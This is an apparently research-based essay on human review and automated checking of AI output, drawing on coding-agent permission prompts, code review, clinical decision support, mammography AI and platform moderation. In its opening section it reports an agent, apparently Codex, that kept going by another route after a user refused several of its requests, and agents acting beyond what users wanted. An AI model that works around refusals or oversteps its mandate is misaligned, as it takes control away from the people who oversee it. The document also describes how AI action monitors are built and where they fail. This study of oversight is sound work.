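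Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permission prompts, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. This fits the small-sample account of defaults, in which people value a precaution less after a run of cases where it made no difference.

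Many respondents said they reserved close review for risky requests. About 77% said they looked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 64% when it was unexpected. If they do this, skimming routine prompts is sensible. But they may be overestimating how carefully they check, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

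One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach. They also warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A tool that learned its permissions from tired users would keep applying decisions they made carelessly.

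### Automated checking becomes the default

In 2026, several companies began replacing the user's approval with a check by another AI model. Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March as an option for Claude Code users. Claude Code still prompted users for approval by default, and they accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Auto mode allows harmless actions such as reading files, as well as edits inside the project folder. An AI model judges the remaining actions in two steps. A quick filter first flags anything that might be dangerous, and the model then reasons at more length about the flagged actions. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries a safer approach. After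 three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 actions were also ones that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so they don't show how well the check handles overreach that people never notice. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

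The company acknowledged that auto mode was arguably worse for anyone who carefully approved every action, and better for people who had turned the prompts off. Whether it is a good default therefore depends on which of these users get it.

From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans ran in auto mode unless the user had set a different default. Users who had set one might see a single message asking whether to switch, and nothing changed for those who had pinned a default. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, although Anthropic planned to change that too. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

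Under these rules, the new default mostly applies to people who had never changed the old one. Someone who had made "no prompts" their default keeps it unless they accept the offer to switch, although they would benefit most from auto mode's check. Many people who kept the old default had written broad allow-rules. Auto mode sets aside the rules that would let almost any command through, so it now checks commands that used to run unchecked. A user who read every prompt no longer gets to review each command unless they choose manual approval again.

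OpenAI added a similar check, Auto-review, to Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an alternative to both frequent approval prompts and full access without prompts. A separate agent decides whether to allow actions that cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox, a restricted area in which Codex can work freely. Users had to turn Auto-review on, so human approval remained the default.

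*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that Cursor, which makes another coding agent, made automated review the default for new users, while existing users had to enable it in the settings. The check blocked about 4% of the actions it examined, and about 7% of chats led to at least one interruption of the user. Neither figure measures how many dangerous actions got through. Comparing Cursor's new and existing users wouldn't reveal the effect of the default, because the two groups also differ in experience. Cursor could have measured that effect by assigning the default at random among new users.

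Anthropic compared harm in sessions with manual approval and sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting records from a live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

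This comparison is observational, and auto mode was still optional at the time. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake could do serious damage, which would raise the share of serious harm in that group. The shares also count only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if both arrangements caused serious harm equally often. Suppose each produced 63 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic didn't publish how many sessions the systems flagged under each arrangement.

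The result could also be biased in the other direction, since agents work longer in auto mode and have more chances to do harm in each session. The result fits the company's claim that automated checking is safer than prompts as people typically use them, but it doesn't show that changing the default would cut serious harm by more than half.

### Habituation or justified trust

Pull requests are a better test of scrutiny than permission prompts, because reviewing them is a task in its own right and comments leave some trace of the effort. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earliest and latest reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests written by AI agents. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025 and came from public GitHub projects that at least 100 users had bookmarked.

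| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the changes | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews left comments without approving the code or formally requesting changes. The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the extremes, and by 6.7 points between the first and second halves of people's reviews. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and 20% didn't change. Line comments fell by 22%.

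Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The pull requests didn't get smaller, so later ones weren't obviously easier to review. Reviewers didn't become more lenient about all code either. In January, they approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those by people in the same projects. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for agents had risen to about 10 points above it. This comparison uses monthly averages for overlapping groups of reviewers and doesn't track each person across both kinds of code.

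Reviewers may have grown careless through habituation, or they may have learned that the code deserved their approval. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that someone with justified trust would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

That argument relies on comments as a measure of inspection, but the number of comments also depends on how many problems there are to find. If the agents' code improved, equally careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less. Even if the code's quality stayed the same, a reviewer who approves a pull request has less reason to comment than one who asks for changes, so the two trends would tend to appear together. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code.

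In another of the study's tests, approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than the calendar date. Improvements in the agents could still explain the change in approval, because a person's review count and the date rise together, and the two are hard to separate when the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews. Experience could also produce justified trust, since someone who has read many of an agent's pull requests knows better where it goes wrong.

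Waiting times don't show whether reviewers became habituated or developed justified trust in AI. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Pull requests probably spent most of that time in a queue, and the records don't show how long anyone spent reading. A growing backlog could also make reviewers hurry without making them trust AI more. Planted bugs would be a much better test, because reviewers would miss more of them over time if they were habituated but not if their trust was justified.

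A larger set of records suggests that the decline in review comments isn't specific to AI code. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from public AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. In both periods, another person reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with detected AI use, but this gap disappeared when they weighted the results by contributor.

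Comments per thousand lines of code fell much further. By June 2026, they were at 36% of the early-2024 rate for pull requests with detected AI use and 46% for the others. Some of the others surely contained undetected AI code, but the similar falls suggest that reviewers were struggling with volume as well as trusting agents more. Regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code. Comments per line also exaggerate any loss of scrutiny if a reviewer can address a long, repetitive change in one comment.

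In these projects, people already reviewed four-fifths of pull requests, so a default that guaranteed a human reviewer would have changed little for most of them. It would have changed more for accounts that submitted at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter, usually with automation, because people reviewed fewer than 30% of theirs.

### More code and thinner review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used company records to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Output then grew faster than the number of reviewers, with the average developer going from 21.2 pull requests per month before the announcement to 44.3 in April 2026.

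The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
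| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Applying the shares to the growth in volume suggests that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, because the unreviewed share grew from 11% to 32% while the total tripled.

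The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly as human review declined. If review had been catching many serious errors, that share might have risen. The number of reversals per developer did rise, to about 1.4 times its earlier level, but total output rose faster. In the two weeks after their AI-written code was merged, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

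The automated reviewers may have caught what people had previously caught. The AI may also have written better code, or the human comments may have been mostly about style and design. The records aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and He and colleagues caution that counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain. They take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

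There was also little sign that reviewers were especially lenient with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. The changes the company labeled as AI-written may have been harder, which would explain some of the extra attention. Still, AI-written code didn't appear to get less scrutiny, which makes overload a better explanation than habituation for the thinner reviews at this company. The two call for different responses, because rotating reviewers might restore their alertness without reducing their workload.

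## Evidence from clinical decision support

Hospitals have had overloaded reviewers for much longer than software companies have. Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses advice about a particular patient while they work. It may enter the usual dose on a prescription, warn that two drugs interact, or remind a doctor that a vaccination is due. Many of these systems follow fixed rules without AI, but researchers have tested their defaults in large randomised trials, and no such trials exist for coding agents. Newer systems use AI to draft messages and read X-rays, and some studies have measured how often clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

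### Preset quantities and doses

Electronic prescription forms often open with the number of tablets already filled in. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* describes a trial of a lower preset for opioid painkillers at 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments, covering 21,331 prescriptions. A preset of 10 tablets raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points. Patients' use of health services didn't clearly differ, so there was no sign that many needed more care because of the smaller quantity.

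The effect is much smaller than the 27-point average in the 2019 meta-analysis of defaults. Doctors prescribe these drugs often and probably already have a number in mind, which should make them harder to sway.

Removing the preset forces an active choice. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compared the four months before and after one emergency department removed the preset quantity for its most commonly prescribed opioid. Prescribing fell, but the study had no comparison hospital, so other efforts to reduce opioid use could have contributed.

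Presets can also do harm when nobody changes them. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority, which collects reports of medical errors, found 324 reports that involved default values in electronic records. Most concerned treatment at the wrong time (200) or a wrong dose (71). Two patients needed treatment or another intervention, according to HealthExec's *Penn. Patient Safety Authority explores "default value" EHR errors*. One had received morphine too soon after the previous dose, and the other case involved a preset dose of muscle relaxant that was higher than intended.

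Of the 168 reports that identified where the wrong value came from, 128 described a failure to change the preset. This doesn't show how often clinicians overlook a bad preset, because nobody reports the many orders in which the preset was right. In another 19 reports, the software had overwritten a value a user had entered. Careful review would have prevented those errors only if someone had checked the value again after the software changed it.

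Erin Sparnon, who wrote the analysis, advised hospitals to consider whether users can easily tell which values a person entered and which the system entered. Pre-filled AI answers raise the same problem. A supervisor who sees "refuse" in a benefits file can't tell whether the caseworker reached that decision or merely left the AI's entry unchanged.

### Consultations ordered unless a doctor cancels

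Like opt-out review, a default that calls in a second clinician creates work for someone, whereas changing a number on a form takes a few seconds. *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* (Raeke, 2024) reports that Kate Courtright and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested such a default, without AI, on more than 34,000 patients in 11 US hospitals. The patients were 65 or older and had dementia, kidney failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung condition). By default, the software ordered a consultation with palliative care specialists, who treat the symptoms and stress of serious illness.

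Each hospital began with usual care, in which a doctor had to request the consultation, and switched to ordering it by default at a randomly chosen time. From then on, the software created an order at 2 p.m. on a patient's second day in hospital and alerted the doctor in charge, who had 24 hours to cancel it. Scott Halpern, the study's senior author, told the GeriPal podcast that cancelling took no more effort than ordering a consultation normally would. The trial therefore reversed what happened if the doctor did nothing, but it didn't make either choice especially difficult.

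The share of patients who had a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, and consultations took place about a day earlier. The 27-point increase happens to match the average in the meta-analysis. Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of the orders, but more than half of the patients never saw a specialist. If the software created an order for every patient, at least 46% had no consultation even though nobody cancelled their order.

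Raeke gives limited staffing as a possible reason. The researchers neither encouraged nor prevented extra hiring, and Halpern said that added posts sometimes disappeared a year later. The researchers also had not expected the specialists to see everyone. They had planned to include patients aged 45 and over, but a pilot year produced too many for the palliative care teams, so they raised the minimum age to 65.

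The default's effect on patients was less clear than its effect on coverage. More patients left hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order, and more went on to hospice care. The share who died in hospital didn't clearly change. Hospital stays, the trial's main outcome, were no shorter overall, although a secondary analysis estimated a 9.6% reduction for patients who had a consultation only because of the default.

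If those patients made up 27% of the total and the default affected nobody else, stays should have fallen by roughly 2.6% across the whole group. The measured fall was 0.5%, with a plausible range from a fall of 3.5% to a rise of 2.5%. The result is therefore compatible with either a useful reduction for the extra patients or no reduction.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar default at 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. An algorithm selected patients by adding up risk factors from published guidelines, so it was closer to a checklist than to a modern AI model. Research staff checked the selected records for mistakes. At the clinics with the default, the clinician then had 48 hours to opt out and was asked to give a reason for doing so. Unless the clinician opted out, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit.

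| Step at the clinics with the default | Patients | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm selected the patient and staff confirmed it | 296 | |
| Clinician did not opt out | 265 | 90% |
| Patient agreed to a visit | 166 | 63% |
| Patient completed a visit within 12 weeks | 130 | 78% |

Overall, 44% of patients completed a visit, compared with 8% under usual care. The last row assumes that every visit came through the default, although clinicians could also refer patients themselves. Patients declined far more often than clinicians opted out, so a study that counted only what clinicians did would have greatly overstated how many visits took place.

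Staff had already removed the algorithm's obvious mistakes, so the low opt-out rate doesn't show that clinicians checked the referrals. The patients whom clinicians opted out also had similar records to the others. But clinicians gave specific reasons for opting patients out, most often that the symptoms weren't severe enough, so at least some had thought about the patient.

Some evidence suggests that the extra consultations weren't a formality. Among patients who completed a first visit, 84% had at least one more under the default, compared with 89% under usual care. Among patients who died during the study, 6 of 92 at the default clinics received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 14 of 87 at the others. Questionnaires showed no improvement in quality of life, but only 78 patients completed one after 24 weeks.

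Doctors may have left these defaults alone partly because somebody else carried out the consultation, so cancelling it saved them little work. A caseworker who has to do each review personally has a much stronger reason to switch reviews off, as many users of coding agents have done. The agency could instead send drafts to a separate team, but without enough staff, many drafts would wait in that team's queue.

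### Alerts that appear unasked

Drug-warning software checks the doctor's decision, whereas a person reviewing an AI draft checks the machine's work. A doctor who dismisses a warning keeps the original prescription and so relies on their own judgment, while someone who approves an AI draft relies on the machine. Both actions take a single click and let the person get on with other work.

Clinicians dismiss most alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite override rates of 49% to 96% in earlier research. They studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York who received almost 1.3 million reminders, such as notices that a patient was due for a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies from 2010 to 2013. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically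 none of the drug warnings.

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations: clinicians may be overloaded, with too many alerts to separate the useful from the useless, or they may become desensitised, responding less to the same alert as the months pass. The results mostly favoured overload. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance of accepting a given reminder, and acceptance was also lower where more reminders repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

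Taken literally, the first figure means that more reminders can lead to fewer actions. A clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on an average of 0.60 per visit. With four reminders, the acceptance rate falls to 14% and the average to 0.56, and with five the average is 0.49. However, the study compared different clinicians, and those who see more reminders also tend to have sicker patients. Adjusting for the number of illnesses may not fully remove this difference, so cutting reminders might help less than calculated here.

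Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not fall steadily, which is evidence against desensitisation. But in another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Effort decay may depend on what the prompts contain as well as how long people have been seeing them. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference, perhaps because a full schedule is easier to manage than repeated interruptions within each appointment.

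More recent work also links the dismissal of alerts to their number and timing. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a survey-based UK study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those with fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may also have had harder shifts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record, because they had usually opened it to do something else.

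Most participants in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) preferred alerts they could choose to open. One nurse said this would give clinicians a moment to consider which option was better for the patient. But these preferences are weak evidence about safety. A doctor who doesn't suspect a drug interaction has no reason to open a warning about it, even though that is when a warning is most useful.

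Override rates, like approval rates, don't show how many of the decisions were right. Ancker and colleagues note that overrides are often justified but that some have preceded serious harm, including deaths. They had more than a million alerts, too many to judge by hand, so they used repetition as a rough sign that an alert was uninformative. Just under a third of the drug warnings were repeats. Even if clinicians were right to dismiss all of these, they also dismissed nearly all of the rest, and the records don't show how many of those should have led to a change in the prescription.

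### AI drafts of messages and treatment plans

Many US doctors now receive AI-drafted replies along with patients' online messages. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages with drafts to check and edit, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed two-thirds of these on average. Only one doctor corrected all four.

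Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. Only 5 of the 20 doctors noticed this last error.

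At least 65% of doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, but only 35% to 45% sent the draft unedited. So for each draft, at least a fifth of the doctors made edits but left the error in. A hospital that treated every edited draft as properly checked would have counted these as successes. Asking the doctors wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

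These doctors still did better than the coding testers, perhaps because checking was their main task and more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. A doctor answering real messages would probably see fewer errors and have less time, but would also be responsible for a real patient. The experiment had no group that wrote replies without AI, so the drafts may not have caused every error that got through. Some doctors might have given the outdated vaccination advice anyway.

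In a five-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in 2023, clinicians could easily ignore AI-drafted replies to patients. Each draft appeared beside the patient's message, with one button to start from the draft and another to start with a blank reply. On average, the 162 clinicians used the draft for 20% of the replies that had one. Those who wrote more replies tended to use drafts for a smaller share of them, so across all clinicians, about one in seven of these replies began with a draft. The clinicians reported less mental strain after the pilot, although the time they spent on messages didn't change.

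The pilot didn't count errors, so the low use of drafts doesn't show that clinicians rejected the right ones. But its result is fairly typical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. These findings look very different from those of the experiment by Biro and colleagues, but the drafts, tasks and patients differed as well as the default setting. A fair test would randomly assign clinicians to a reply box that opens either blank or with the draft in it, with the same errors planted in both groups' drafts.

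Whether a draft saves time also depends on how much editing it needs. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that clinicians at NYU replied about 20 seconds faster with drafts, but that reviewing and editing could cancel out some of the gain. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, the family doctor Tim Burdick estimates that a draft brings a substantial benefit only if the doctor edits less than 30% of it. Someone who has to change 75% may be better off writing from scratch.

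One of Dartmouth's examples also shows why a reviewer has to do more than check the sentences in a draft. A 32-year-old woman on acid reflux medication wrote about constant nausea, and the AI draft suggested that adjusting to the drug might require a change in diet. The doctor instead asked whether she might be pregnant. The draft could be a poor reply even if everything in it was true. Doctors who write a reply from scratch have to think of possible causes themselves, a step they can skip when a fluent draft already suggests one.

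AI scribes, which draft a medical note from a recording of an appointment, are likely to raise a similar difficulty. The doctor can check the note against their memory of the appointment, so a false statement should be easier to catch than in a reply to a stranger's message. But an omitted symptom may be much harder to notice, particularly if the doctor reads a whole day's notes in the evening.

AI advice can also influence clinicians who don't accept it outright. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose a treatment plan from a grid that combined different amounts of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. Advice shifted their choices towards the recommended plans, and the shift wasn't clearly smaller when the advice was poor. But with poor advice, clinicians who chose a plan one step away from the AI's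 were far more likely to pick the best treatment than those who chose one further away. Software that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would count these nearby choices as rejections, even though the advice may have shaped them.

### When radiologists see the AI's reading

Breast screening resembles the benefits agency in that the cases reviewers need to catch are rare. Only about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a July 2026 study in which 10 people trained to read mammograms, or breast X-rays, examined 60 cases, first without AI and six weeks later with AI marks on the images. For the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

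Cameras tracked where the readers looked. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the study's lead author, Adnan Taib, attributes the missed cancers to less searching. Readers' eyes did rest on fewer spots per second in these images, but the rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. A drop of about 6% seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers they had found before. Readers may have shown automation bias, looking at many of the same places but judging them harmless because the AI had left them unmarked.

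Readers coped better when the AI marked something harmless. They correctly cleared 39% of these cases with AI, up from 21% without it. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score. In one example with three low scores, the number of readers raising a false alarm fell from six without AI to two with it. Low scores may have reassured readers, as missing marks did. The study used only one AI product, and its test set contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening would, so the figures don't measure how many cancers AI causes radiologists to miss in practice.

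Experience reduces the influence of wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and a simulated AI system that gave 10 correct suggestions before making a mistake. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

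Radiologists don't always defer to an AI more than to a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists checked first opinions from either an AI or another radiologist, assigned at random. The odds that they overturned a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This may partly reflect what the errors looked like, since an AI can make mistakes that no radiologist would. Better correction didn't produce better results overall, because the AI raised more false alarms. At a realistic cancer rate, 20.8% of women would have been recalled for further tests when the AI gave the first opinion, compared with 16.8% when a radiologist did.

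### Readings on request and readings by default

*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) came close to directly comparing opt-in with automatic advice. Twelve readers examined 200 cases twice. In one session, the software's marks appeared automatically after the readers had recorded their own findings. In the other, readers saw a mark and its suspicion score only if they asked about that spot. A score based on both cancers found and false alarms rose from 0.57 without help to 0.62 with marks on request, but didn't change with automatic marks.

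A reader who asks about a spot has already noticed it and wants a second opinion. Automatic marks are meant to reveal spots the reader has overlooked, but most are false alarms, and readers learn to disregard them. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) reports that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of such marks. Both studies used software from before modern AI, which is more accurate, so automatic marks may be more useful today.

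In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. Radiologists could choose whether to use AI for each mammogram, but two radiologists had to read every mammogram either way. The AI labelled the least suspicious scans "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious scans, it had a safety net that raised an alert only after a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious.

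Some radiologists read the scans labelled "normal" in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function, and because sharing notes was easier when colleagues used the same software. As a result, the safety net was off for many of the scans where it could have helped. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, 3,140 scans were suspicious enough to trigger the safety net.

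When extra checking is opt-in, people can therefore choose the cases that are easiest to check instead of those that most need it. The earlier arithmetic for the benefits agency assumed that they would choose the doubtful ones. If checking a doubtful file takes several more steps than checking an easy one, a caseworker may choose the easy one instead.

The safety net worked fairly well where radiologists used it. They changed their assessment after 1,077 of its 2,233 alerts (48%), which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That acceptance rate is high compared with the rate for the drug warnings in New York. The alerts appeared for fewer than 1% of scans and always contradicted a judgment the radiologist had just made, which may be why radiologists took them seriously. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer.

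Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, after adjustment for which scans they chose to read with it. Recalls for further tests were about equally common. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways, but an observational study can't rule out every difference between the groups.

Radiologists saw the "normal" label before reading a scan themselves, and it shortened their reading time to a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for scans with no label or alert. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women to find 20 cancers among about 155,000 scans labelled "normal". That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole.

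Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the scans the AI labelled "normal", radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read and the cancer detection rate would have been almost the same. The calculation can't count cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, and the label could have added to these by making radiologists less careful.

Cancers that appear between screenings provide a later check on what screening missed. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard double reading or to screening in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), 1.55 women per 1,000 had such a cancer in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The plausible range for the difference runs from 35% fewer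 of these cancers with AI to 18% more. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

This is strong evidence that an organisation can remove some human checks without missing more cases if a good system chooses which checks to remove. It doesn't show that a reviewer works better when the AI's opinion comes first. Joann Elmore, who co-leads a US trial called PRISM, wrote in a comment on Topol's newsletter that radiologists usually see the AI report before the images, which could change how they look at the images. BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* lists a US study with a planned 400,000 participants in which the AI report is the first image on the screen. The study's comparison group gets no AI, so its main results, expected after March 2028, won't show whether radiologists do better when the report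 appears only after their own reading.

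## Evidence from content moderation

In the Swedish breast-screening trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. On large social media platforms, by contrast, software often removes posts before a person has looked at them, and a person might check the removal only if the user complains. The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, requires platforms to publish figures on these decisions. The figures cover hundreds of millions of decisions but contain much less information about how carefully people check them.

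### The path of a post

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how the company handled posts in the first half of 2025. Matching software looks for copies of material Meta has already found to break its rules, and AI models estimate how likely a new post is to break them. The software then leaves the post alone, shows it to fewer people, removes it or queues it for a moderator. Severe violations and fast-spreading posts get priority in the queue.

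| What the software does | What happens if no user acts | How a user can ask for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the post in the queue | A moderator reviews it | No request needed |
| Removes the post | The post stays down | The person who posted it complains |
| Leaves the post up | The post stays up | Someone reports it |

The moderation queue is the closest example here of opt-out review, because a moderator looks at the post without any user asking. But software selects the posts for the queue, so a harmless post that the AI marks for removal with high confidence may never reach a moderator.

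A platform must tell users when it removes or restricts their posts and explain why, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. A user who disagrees can complain to the platform and later go to an independent dispute body or a court.

### How many removals a person sees first

TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and no person reviewed 94.1% of these removals (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The company had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. On Facebook, software made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and other non-commercial content in the EU in the first half of 2025. The share was 99% for spam but only 11% for violence and incitement, where the meaning of a post depends more on context.

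TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Drecksler's figures imply that it had 3,674 moderators at the time. To check every removal beforehand, each moderator would have had to review about 240 per working day, at less than two minutes each, even if all of them worked full time and did nothing else. Opt-out review of every removal therefore seems possible in theory, but only with hurried checks or many more staff.

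The EU also keeps a public database of the explanations that platforms send to users. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined 630 million entries from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its entries as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, although their own reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all its entries as manual, even though the moderation was almost instantaneous.

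The totals also conflict. TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its rules, but the database contains only 169 million. Some of the differences between platforms probably come from how they fill in the forms, so the database is an unreliable measure of how many decisions people reviewed.

### Complaints and who decides them

Users challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a Danish government study, compares eight platforms in the second half of 2025:

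| Platform | Complaints per month | Share fully or partly reversed | Median hours to handle a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,512,718 | 46% | 1.9 |
| Instagram | 1,413,398 | 40% | 0.2 |
| Facebook | 1,082,032 | 30% | 1.1 |
| X | 105,156 | 6% | 104 |
| YouTube | 66,675 | 27% | 4 |
| Pinterest | 55,237 | 28% | 7.3 |
| LinkedIn | 24,630 | 69% | 7 |
| Snapchat | 21,321 | 12% | 11 |

These rates are hard to compare. X's 6% is low mainly because three-quarters of its complaints never reached a decision. Among those that did, the rate must have been about 24%. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* reports about 7 million YouTube complaints over the same half-year, with a reversal rate of 9.6%. The Danish figures imply only about 400,000, so the two sources probably cover different parts of the service.

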